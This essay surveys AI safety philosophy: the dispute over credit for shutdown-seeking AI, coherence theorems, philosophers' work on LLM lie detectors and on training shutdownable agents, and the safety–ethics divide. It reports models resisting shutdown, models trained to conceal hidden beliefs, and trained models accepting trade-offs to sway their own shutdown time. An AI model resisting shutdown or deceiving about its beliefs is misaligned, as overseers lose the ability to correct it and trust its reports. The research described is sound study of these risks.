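Christopher King commented that he thought someone had proposed this before, but he wasn't sure when. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known on LessWrong, agreed, saying that the draft's own citations showed this and that the new version added nothing particularly new or good. Goldstein replied that the 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues had considered such agents only briefly before dismissing them, and he asked for other examples. Gwern answered that he hadn't "bothered to track the idea because it's not useful".

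Another philosopher from the Center for AI Safety joined in, evidently Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, since he referred to Goldstein's work on language agents as partly his own. He called it "an epistemic train wreck" to say that earlier work exists and then refuse to identify it. When he referees a paper that seems unoriginal, he said, he considers it his job to find a published source for the idea. If the experts don't know of one, he considers the paper useful because it gives others something to cite.

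One of Gwern's defenders reasonably replied that the idea had come up repeatedly over about ten years. He said he could summarise the earlier discussions but not easily find them, because they were scattered through comment threads and used many different terms. Gwern said he kept careful references only for ideas he thought were good. Other readers took the philosophers' side, and one called the dismissal a red flag.

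The two sides used different standards of originality. In a journal, an idea counts as new if nobody has published it, while on a forum it can seem old because regular users remember discussing it. The journal standard, which Kirk-Giannini used, is better for giving credit, since an author can't cite a conversation that nobody can find. But if the regulars had good reasons for rejecting an idea, a new paper should still answer them.

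Goldstein and Robinson did cite some earlier work, including Soares and colleagues and a 2016 paper suggesting that a learning agent would seek shutdown if its rewards were always negative. Their contribution was a detailed defence of shutdown-seeking as a safety strategy, and nobody in the thread identified an earlier one.

The closest candidate was another LessWrong post, a recent one called *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*. Meeseeks are cartoon characters who want to finish a task so that they can cease to exist, and judging by its title, the post had much the same idea as the paper. It was mentioned in a reply that reads as if one of the paper's authors wrote it. The published paper does not cite the post, and its reference list has the same 15 works as the draft.

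The paper's references include a LessWrong post by Ajeya Cotra, and a footnote gives the web address of another post without its author or title. Someone tracing the idea's history through citations would easily find Cotra's post but would miss the dispute over who first proposed shutdown-seeking.

### What changed before publication

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) kept the proposal and most of the wording of the forum post but said more about how the proposal could go wrong. Several forum commenters had worried that such an AI might do something terrible because that would be the quickest way to get people to turn it off. The published version gives the example of an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but makes disturbing pictures instead. Its designers could respond with a "slow shutdown", which leaves it running with too little computing power to do more harm.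 The AI would then have less reason to misbehave.

Some of the credit for these changes is hard to assign. In their paper, Goldstein and Robinson thank an anonymous reviewer for suggesting that, if an AI tries to take power from humanity before shutting down, people could simply let it shut down. They don't thank any forum commenter, though one made nearly the same suggestion, that people should immediately comply with plausible threats from such an AI. The reviewer may have thought of it independently or may have been the commenter.

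Referees and commenters both asked what an AI would regard as itself. A reviewer suggested that an AI might identify with all its copies and try to destroy the whole world to make sure none was left on. Gwern worried instead that an AI that didn't think of its modified copies as itself would have no reason to turn them off.

Gwern also had more practical objections. He asked what shutdown would mean for AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to carry out a task. Engineers can compress a model, retrain it or combine it with another, and if some of the resulting versions lost the desire to shut down, they would be the ones that kept running. He doubted that rewarding an AI for pressing a button in a training environment would make it want to shut down anywhere else.

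Goldstein answered some of this in the thread, saying that for certain agents, shutdown could mean that they stop adding to their memory. Gwern replied that an agent could still act on the memories it already had. The published paper doesn't mention AutoGPT, and it repeats the proposal about rewarding button presses nearly word for word. If a referee raised Gwern's training objection, the paper shows no sign of it.

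### Correcting the forums

Forums can also repeat a mistake for years. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that people in AI safety had spent about fifteen years citing theorems that don't exist. The theorems were supposed to show that an agent that doesn't act as if it is maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when a better one is available. This seems to imply that any sufficiently advanced AI will maximise something, which is a premise in many arguments for existential risk.

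The theorem people usually have in mind, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that an agent has complete preferences, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or rates them as exactly equal. It doesn't show that an agent without complete preferences will make bad choices.

The student who can't rank law against music, even if law pays slightly more, could swap a well-paid law job for a job in music, and then swap that for a law job that pays less than the first. She would end up worse off than when she started. She can avoid this by refusing any job that is worse than one she has already given up. She then makes no choices that are bad by her own standards, although her preferences are still incomplete.

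Readers of *There are no coherence theorems* on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether it was right. One was struck that Eliezer Yudkowsky could write about the subject so confidently and still be wrong, "if this post is right". Another said that the post seemed wrong, but that he was too busy to go into detail. He added that the title was certainly wrong, because the theorems the post discussed were real. An editor would probably disregard a referee's report with so little detail, but forum readers had to decide for themselves how much weight to give the comment.

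A better objection was that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. A looser definition would include any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must be coherent in some way. Thornley replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem might well meet that definition, but that the argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility would still have a false premise. This seems right, because changing which results count as coherence theorems doesn't fix the argument.

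People on the forums had already questioned that argument. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defended a version of it against Rohin Shah and probably others. She began by admitting that she hadn't read everything about it on LessWrong or elsewhere, which few authors would say in a journal article. The debate continued after Thornley's post. The following year, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) offered a theorem for a simplified world where each action has only one possible result, and used it to address what he considered common confusions.

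Thornley's post scored 108 on the Effective Altruism Forum, but scores depend heavily on who is reading. He posted his draft on the shutdown problem to two forums on the same day, and it had 79 points on LessWrong and 35 on the Effective Altruism Forum in a list of later posts under *Shutdown-Seeking AI*.

Institutions also value forum posts differently. The Center for AI Safety's page on Elliott Thornley lists his coherence post as research, directly above the paper on shutdown. Most university hiring committees would probably give the paper far more weight.

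Priority disputes can be friendlier than the one over shutdown-seeking. A commenter on D'Alessandro's draft linked to a paper of his own that he thought made a similar argument, which let D'Alessandro check the claim for himself. D'Alessandro thanked him and said he would read the paper. The commenter then remembered that he had dropped the part about deontology after an early draft.

When forum writers proposed making AI respect people's "boundaries", the philosopher D'Alessandro told them that philosophers had been discussing similar ideas since at least Robert Nozick in the 1970s. He encouraged them to look at that literature before reinventing its ideas, and linked to two encyclopedia articles.

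### Anonymous review after a public draft

Double-anonymous review doesn't work well when the author has already posted the paper. Goldstein and Robinson posted theirs under its eventual published title before submitting it to a journal. D'Alessandro changed his title, but a search for some of his sentences would have led to the forum post. Thornley also changed his title, but then gave the old one, *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, in a footnote to an archived version. The Global Priorities Institute released his working paper before the journal issue came out, with an abstract that begins with the same sentences as the published one.

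Even a conscientious referee who didn't search for the author might have already seen the draft, because the best-qualified referees followed AI safety and many of them probably read these forums. The drafts may not have done much harm to anonymity, since referees in such a small field might have guessed who wrote a paper anyway. The loss of anonymity is worse for unknown authors, who benefit most when a referee can't compare their names with more famous ones.

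Public drafts can also affect editors. Kirk-Giannini, one of the two guest editors of the AI safety issue, had publicly defended Goldstein and Robinson against the charge that their idea was old. He had mainly asked the critics for evidence, and the other guest editor, Dan Hendrycks, may have handled the paper. Still, an editor who has argued with an author's critics will find it harder to judge the paper impartially. Outsiders can at least read the forum thread, whereas they would not know about a similar private conversation.

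### Too few referees, and papers written by machines

*Philosophical Studies* received more than 30 papers for the AI safety issue. D'Alessandro thanks two referees. If every submission had two, the editors needed more than 60 reports, plus any on revised versions. Many of the people best able to write those reports had submitted papers themselves.

Language models could make this shortage worse, because they can produce a plausible philosophy paper in minutes and a referee may need a day or more to assess it. In a June 2026 study of the job market, Lassiter mentions in passing that journal editors are receiving "AI slop", meaning poor machine-written text, as submissions. He gives no figures and names no journals, so the remark is weak evidence of how common the problem is. It also isn't specifically about AI safety papers.

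An editor could save time by relying on authors' reputations, but anonymous review is meant to prevent that. Forum readers can stop reading a bad post after one paragraph, but many bad posts would still make the good ones harder to find.

Some uses of language models are unproblematic. The reader who posted a machine-made summary of D'Alessandro's draft said how he had made it and asked whether it contained any glaring errors. An editor who receives a machine-written paper without such a notice has to work out whether the argument is good and whether anyone has checked it.

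### Possible remedies

The Center for AI Safety's fellows posted drafts for open comment before submitting them to a journal. This could work better if authors sent the editor a link to the comments. Referees could write their reports before seeing the link, so that it didn't reveal the author's name too early, and then read the comments before the editor decided. For the paper on shutdown-seeking AI, they could have asked the authors to answer Gwern's objection about training. Authors could also thank commenters by name or pseudonym, as they already thank anonymous referees.

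Overlay journals would go further. They arrange reviews of papers that authors have already put in an open archive, such as PhilArchive, and link to the accepted versions instead of hosting them. That could remove most of the wait between acceptance and publication, which was over five months for Goldstein and Robinson. But overlay journals wouldn't add referees, and they would make it even harder to keep authors anonymous.

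Journals can also publish more short replies, either one at a time or together with a target article. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that language agents would probably increase the risks from AI, because making AI systems easier to align also makes them easier for malicious people to control. *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, a short paper by Kirk-Giannini that he has also put online as a draft, gives reasons to doubt this. A reply can correct one step of an argument without the literature review that a full article needs. But referees usually still have to review it, so the exchange is much slower than a forum thread.

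Forum writers have a simpler way to deal with outdated work. In February 2024 Thornley posted a proposal for solving the shutdown problem with incomplete preferences, updated from a contest entry, and later added a notice at the top that another post had superseded it. Journals could attach similar notices to claims about current technology. Goldstein and Robinson's published paper includes disobeying human orders among the dangerous capabilities that AIs "don't currently possess", but in the later experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, some leading models resisted being shut down. The paper carries its acceptance date but no warning that this claim may be out of date.

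## What do philosophers publish at machine learning venues?

Some philosophers now run experiments on AI models or write papers with computer scientists, but they seem to publish little of this work at machine learning conferences. Two well-known examples appeared in *Philosophical Studies* instead. One is a long paper on preferences by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and the other is *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which reports tests of lie detectors. The clearest exception is *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in a machine learning journal.

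### Deadlines, page limits and author order

Machine learning researchers usually prefer publishing at conferences to publishing in journals. The leading general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each has one deadline a year, sends papers to several referees, gives authors a short period to respond, and announces decisions about three or four months after the deadline. Authors can revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference. The three conferences accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions.

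Machine learning venues usually limit the main text to eight to ten pages. Authors can put proofs and extra results in an appendix, but referees don't have to read it. The paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which appeared in a journal, fills 51 pages. At a machine learning venue, a philosopher who wants to answer every serious objection would have to leave out most of the answers or put them in the appendix.

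Most papers at machine learning conferences report a new method or result. In 2024 ICML introduced a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Position papers suit philosophers better, though they still have to be short and interest machine learning researchers.

The order of authors also means different things in the two fields. In machine learning, the first author has normally done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. Philosophers mostly write alone, and co-authors often list themselves alphabetically, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne did. A hiring committee in philosophy might therefore assume that someone listed last of eleven contributed almost nothing, when that person may have led the project.

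The credit such a committee gives for a conference paper is mostly guesswork. Many philosophers know which journals are hard to get into, but fewer know whether a NeurIPS paper is a bigger achievement than a workshop paper. A junior philosopher is probably safer with a journal article, especially when applying to a department where nobody works on AI.

AIES, a smaller conference on AI, ethics and society, explicitly invites philosophical work. According to Pattison's newsletter, its 2025 rules limited papers to ten two-column pages and required double-anonymous review. They also included a "non-archival" option, which let authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, so they could still send it to a journal. ICML's 2026 workshop on philosophy and language models was also open to philosophers, but workshop papers usually count for less than main conference papers. Nobody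 seems to have counted the philosophers at AIES, at the larger conferences or at FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency.

### 2,328 safety papers, and how many philosophers?

A 2026 survey of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR measured the growth of AI safety research in machine learning. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The four classes were AI safety (risks from advanced or misaligned systems); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then sorted the safety papers into 17 topics and scored how central safety was to each paper.

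| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety's share of accepted papers grew about 25-fold, with the biggest jump between 2023 and 2024. The survey's definition of safety is narrower than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, since a paper on biased lending software would go under ethics and fairness. According to the survey, the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy. The model's reasoning for each paper is published, so anyone can check a sample. Lassiter estimated the rate of such errors for job ads, but the survey's summary doesn't include an estimate of how many papers the model misclassified.

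The survey's data can't show how many of the 2,328 papers have an author in a philosophy department, because the second search, of the full texts, used a fixed list of safety organisations, programmes and funders that didn't include university departments. Searching the first pages for the word "philosophy" would help, but it would miss some people. Thornley's paper, for instance, gives his affiliation only as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

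The topics of safety papers at machine learning venues suggest that philosophers write few of them. Interpretability has 657 papers and alignment training has 457. Four topics that people can write about without running experiments (agent foundations, policy and governance, strategy and forecasting, and AI welfare) have 63 in total, under 3 per cent of the safety papers. Philosophers may also have co-written interpretability papers, so 63 isn't an upper limit. But even if only one safety paper in a hundred had a philosopher as an author, that would be 23 papers, about as many as in the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies*.

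Machine learning also depends less on the established safety organisations than philosophy does. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available to the survey, 150 (16 per cent) had backing from a listed organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. In philosophy, fellows of the Center for AI Safety were first authors of at least eight of the 22 papers in the special issue.

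The survey leaves out journals, preprints and workshops, so it misses most of the work described below.

### Philosophers test lie detectors

In their forum post *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann introduced their paper with the words "we're both philosophers, not ML people". They wanted to know whether probes could detect what a language model believes.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe on Meta's LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had developed the first kind. Researchers give the model thousands of statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", record its internal activity at the end of each one, and train the probe to predict the label from that activity. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes of this kind on six subjects and tested them on a seventh. The probes were right between 69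 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the subject and which layer of the model they read.

Then the two philosophers added the word "not" to the statements. The table gives results for probes that read the model's last layer. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Statements tested | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 83% | 72% |
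| Negated statements, no negations in training | 41% | 56% |
| Negated statements, some negations in training | 53% | 57% |

Probes trained without negated statements did worse than chance in five of six tests. In the last row, the probes barely beat chance even though their training data included the original version of every negated statement. They had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the training data but wasn't truth.

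The other kind of probe doesn't need labels. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed giving the model pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and training a probe to assign each statement a probability. One training penalty is the square of the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. The other is the square of the smaller probability, which discourages assigning 0.5 to everything. The total penalty is 0.16 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01.

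This penalty does not depend on which statement is true. On LLaMA 30b, the probes achieved low penalties but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, when the lowest possible accuracy was 50 per cent. Most had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for statements without "not" and 0.04 for statements with it.

Better data might fix these particular failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that the methods have a deeper problem. A researcher can label only statements already known to be true or false, so a probe might learn "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by person X" instead of "true". Requiring coherence doesn't solve this, because the probabilities that a statement is "true and widely believed" and that it is "false or not widely believed" also add up to 1.

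Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. In one thought experiment, a forecaster has an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster does very well by predicting the opposite of whatever his uncle says, but these forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle doesn't use them when he buys shares. Harding's condition that a model must use the information in a representation is based on the same point.

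Some critics say that a system trained only to predict the next word can't be tracking the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that tracking the truth might be a good way to predict words. They consider whether a model does so largely an empirical question, and they don't conclude that language models have no beliefs.

The work needed resources beyond a laptop and library access. In the published paper, Levinstein and Herrmann thank the Center for AI Safety for the use of its computers, and Azaria and Mitchell for their code and data. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and a Mellon fellowship each supported either Levinstein or Herrmann.

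### What later tests found

LLaMA 30b is very old by 2026 standards, and the exact scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the claim in the paper's title has held up better.

The largest test comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors generally did better on more capable models. But safety researchers worry most about lies that a model has learned to tell in training, so Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One treated every user as a woman. When it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, but when asked whether it knew the user's gender, it said it didn't.

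On these models, the three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning had median scores of 50 to 65 per cent, down from 81 to 85 per cent. Guessing would score 50. A fourth detector, which reads the reasoning, scored 82 per cent, but this overstates its accuracy because the researchers had also used the written reasoning to confirm that the models held the hidden beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might still help as one auditing tool among several.

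They also found little evidence that the deceptive models in earlier experiments believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just be repeating it. Levinstein and Herrmann had raised the related worry that researchers were measuring beliefs without a clear account of what counts as a belief in a language model. They tried to give such an account in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which takes its conditions partly from decision theory and formal epistemology.

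Another test supports their warning about "believed by person X". In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to identify the false ones, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character.

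Philosophers are still doing experiments of this kind. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) points out that people can deceive without lying. A model asked which industry a chip company works in might answer that the company originally made LEDs, which is true but misleading. Berger, who works at a philosophy institute in Bochum, trained truth probes on three small models. The probes flagged about 80 per cent of lies but only about half of the misleading answers. When trained on short dialogues instead of isolated statements, they flagged between 64 and 83 per cent of the misleading answers.

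*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Smolin and Wilder (2026), an economist and a machine learning researcher, reports the most encouraging result for anyone who thinks models have beliefs. Instead of using probes, Smolin and Wilder start from interpretationism, a philosophical theory on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them, and is rational, predicts its actions well enough. They test whether the predictions work, without claiming that the theory is true.

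For example, they gave a model a patient's data and asked it 16 questions. Some were about how likely the patient was to have kidney disease, and others were about whether to order a test or accept a bet at certain odds. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. This worked well for the most capable models, and it also worked when the models played a game of hidden roles or forecast the results of social science experiments. Weaker models were much less consistent.

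Smolin and Wilder also found that a capable model's stated probability is a fairly good guide to the belief they infer. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann had said that researchers couldn't trust models' reports of their own beliefs. Both claims may be right, because a model has no obvious reason to lie in answer to a question about a stranger's kidneys, while a lie detector has to work when the model does have a reason to lie.

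### Eleven authors and a social contract

Joint work on alignment theory combines moral philosophy with ideas from cognitive science and computing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, argue that the standards people negotiate for an AI system should suit its social role. A student may want an AI tutor to write their essay, but a good tutor wouldn't, and people who rely on the student's qualifications also have an interest in how the tutor behaves.

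Agreeing on such standards takes time, and an AI agent may have to act within seconds. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, a 2025 preprint that Pattison summarises, proposes that AI systems use shortcuts to approximate the agreement of everyone affected, much as people do. Contractualism requires principles that everyone affected would accept, but an AI system usually can't work out what those are.

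An agent that books restaurant tables could follow a fixed rule against reserving five tables and cancelling four, because restaurants and other diners would clearly object. If a hospital asked the same agent to find beds after a flood, a fixed rule might give a terrible answer, and it would be worth using more computing time to work out what patients, staff and other hospitals could each accept. The hard part is telling the two kinds of case apart, and an agent that mistakes an unusual case for a routine one will confidently apply the fixed rule.

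The preprint has eleven authors. Sydney Levine is first, Zhi-Xuan is third, and Seth Lazar and Iason Gabriel, the best-known contributors to the philosophical debate about alignment, are tenth and eleventh. A machine learning researcher would probably read the last two places as a sign of seniority, but a philosopher on a hiring committee might not. This difference matters little to Lazar or Gabriel, who already have jobs, but it matters more to a junior philosopher in the middle of such a list, whose contribution is unclear under either convention.

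### Training agents not to care when they stop

Thornley's work on shutdown began as decision theory and became a training method. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025), he proposes agents that prefer one course of action to another only if both last equally long before shutdown. Such an agent prefers an hour of good work to an hour of bad work, but has no preference between working for one hour and working for two, and chooses between them at random.

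Thornley argues that choosing at random need not lead an agent to resist shutdown half the time, because real agents are never certain when they will be switched off and so choose between sets of probabilities. He proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences will never give anything up to make a later shutdown, or an earlier one, more likely. Resisting shutdown normally requires giving something up. The proof doesn't show whether advanced agents would meet the further conditions.

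Thornley and colleagues tested the training method on very simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary reward for coins would teach an agent to press the button whenever the extra time would let it reach better coins. The researchers instead reduce the reward each time the agent repeats a run length it has already chosen often.

The method multiplies the reward by λ raised to the power *N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *N* is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current run's length. Suppose λ is 0.5, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in its first two runs. In the third run, the power is 1 for a short run and −1 for a long one, so the agent gets half the normal reward for a short run and twice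 the normal reward for a long one. The agent can't alternate between lengths, because every run looks the same to it and it doesn't know which lengths it chose before. Its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

The agents learned to do this, and they needed little more training than ordinary agents to collect coins well. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* was published in 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal without fixed deadlines. The NeurIPS 2025 website also lists it, but conference websites include workshop papers, so the listing doesn't prove the paper was part of the main conference.

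Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others then tried the method on language models in *Towards shutdownable agents*. They trained four models, with between 8 and 20 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about when to be shut down and how well to do a task. They scored the randomness of the models' choices from 0, for always choosing the same shutdown time, to 1, for choosing each of two times equally often. The models scored below 0.06 with ordinary training and between 0.65 and 0.88 with the new method. They almost always chose the better work for whichever time they picked.

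A harder test examined whether the models would accept doing worse work to influence their own shutdown. In one question, a model summarising a legal case has a 35 per cent chance of a late shutdown, and can raise it to 75 per cent by writing a script. The script takes time, so the summary will be two points worse whenever shutdown comes. The average score still rises, from 5.1 to 5.5, because late shutdowns allow better work. An agent of the kind Thornley wants would not write the script. Compared with ordinary training, the new method cut the share of answers that accepted such trades by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when the gain in average score was small. This is progress, but the theory calls for agents that never accept such trades, and training a model to answer a question about a script is much easier than training it not to write a real one.

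Thorstad notes that usefulness is measured relative to the best score possible for the time the agent runs. In one of the training questions, the best work scores 5 if the model stops early and 9 if it stops late. A model that does the best work but stops early half the time averages 7 rather than 9, yet counts as perfectly useful. Cullen and her colleagues chose this measure because rewarding the higher average would teach the model to prefer a later shutdown. They suggest that companies could give agents control over their running time only during training. The agents would then have no reason to stop early in actual use, but the experiments don't test whether that holds outside simple tasks.

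The April version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) reported near-maximum randomness for a single language model. On 7 October 2026, the researchers announced that some of their earlier results were partly due to the order in which the options appeared. They reran the experiments with larger models and shuffled options, and the figures above come from those reruns. The abstract on the ICLR 2026 website still gives the old result, which overstates how well the method worked.

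## How do AI safety philosophers relate to established digital ethics?

AI safety philosophers and digital ethicists work on many of the same problems and apply for many of the same jobs, but they disagree about which harms matter most. Some philosophers belong to both groups and want to bring them together. Others think that AI safety helps shield technology companies from moral criticism, and they would rather expose this than join the field.

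The two groups had different starting points. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence, and to a 2016 paper that turned such worries into five engineering problems, including how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating. It traces digital ethics to applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. The table is simplified, since someone like Iason Gabriel could go in either column.

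| | AI safety philosophers | Digital ethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Common training | Decision theory, logic, moral theory | Applied ethics, political philosophy, social studies of technology |
| Main outlets | Forums, working papers, then *Philosophical Studies* | Specialist journals, and the conferences AIES and FAccT |
| Main funders | Donors worried about catastrophe | Universities and public research funders |
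| Typical question | Would a capable agent let people switch it off? | Who is responsible when software wrongly refuses someone a loan? |

AI safety philosophers and digital ethicists had disagreed for several years before many outsiders noticed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) say that press coverage, open letters and social media posts then made the tension much more visible. When one open letter warned about powerful future systems, some researchers replied that it dwelt on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

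### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Digital ethicists say that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is already harming, and that this suits AI companies. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", which provoked a reply called *Big bang, low bar*. AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group, is milder in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks longtermism and effective altruism "receive outsized resources" because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

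*A Sleight of Hand* (2024), a commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, objects to multiplying tiny reductions in extinction risk by huge future populations. If the future could hold ten million billion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives on average, more than most projects for people alive today could save. The commentary dismisses this kind of reasoning as "a nifty trick" that often benefits the people who use it.

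AI safety philosophers reply that present and future harms lie on a continuum, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition implies, and that future harms get too little attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also question each step of the distraction argument. According to that argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype diverts people from real harms. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused the worry. They also doubt that more hype has to mean less attention to present harms, since companies care a lot about immediate harms that could damage their brands. They accept, however, that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could be a distraction.

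Some on the safety side complain in turn that an engineer told a model should be more just or inclusive may have no idea what to change. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

Roytburg and Miller counted papers at 12 machine learning and related conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. These similar totals are hard to reconcile with the claim that one field is crowding out the other. However, the safety total includes many papers on ordinary system reliability, so research on catastrophe could still be scarce.

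### An experiment with 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction make people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines and opening texts about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years, or the size of their impact. The June experiment included all three ratings.

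The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
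| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would probably have looked significant by chance. Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the distraction argument predicts. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the change didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. In June, participants also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about equal to them for impact.

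*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured the opinions of people who had just read a few headlines. Someone can rate both kinds of harm as very serious, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, saying that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself said only, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

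### Catastrophe by accumulation

Atoosa Kasirzadeh tried to join the two agendas by changing what counts as an existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which later appeared in the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies*, she contrasts decisive with accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when people lose control of a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and interact, weakening society until it can't recover from a further shock.

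For example, forged videos might destroy people's trust in the news while automation put many of them out of work and AI-assisted hackers kept disrupting banks. None of these would end civilisation alone, but a government that nobody believed, with no money and a failing banking system, might not survive a war or pandemic it could once have handled.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already connected present harms with extinction, arguing that existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse even if nobody ever builds an AI with goals of its own. Kasirzadeh thought the accumulative view still lacked a robust defence in philosophy, and hoped that supplying one would lead to "a more unified and constructive dialogue".

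Her distinction lets a researcher on disinformation contribute to work on existential risk without believing in superintelligence. It may not satisfy a digital ethicist who thinks an unfair loan refusal is wrong because of what it does to the applicant, whether or not it makes collapse more likely. Someone who ranks harms by existential risk will put the refusal near the bottom if it contributes almost nothing to collapse, so the two sides could agree on the framework and still disagree about priorities. The accumulative hypothesis is also hard to test because it depends on interactions among many different harms over decades.

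### What 3,550 papers have in common

Kasirzadeh later looked for common ground in the research itself. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, first distinguish four ways of dealing with the dispute:

- Radical confrontation means trying mainly to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement means refusing to discuss the disagreement, often by telling everyone to concentrate on technical work.
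- Compartmentalised coexistence means sharing conferences and committees but keeping to separate sessions and agendas.
- Critical bridging means stating the disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together.

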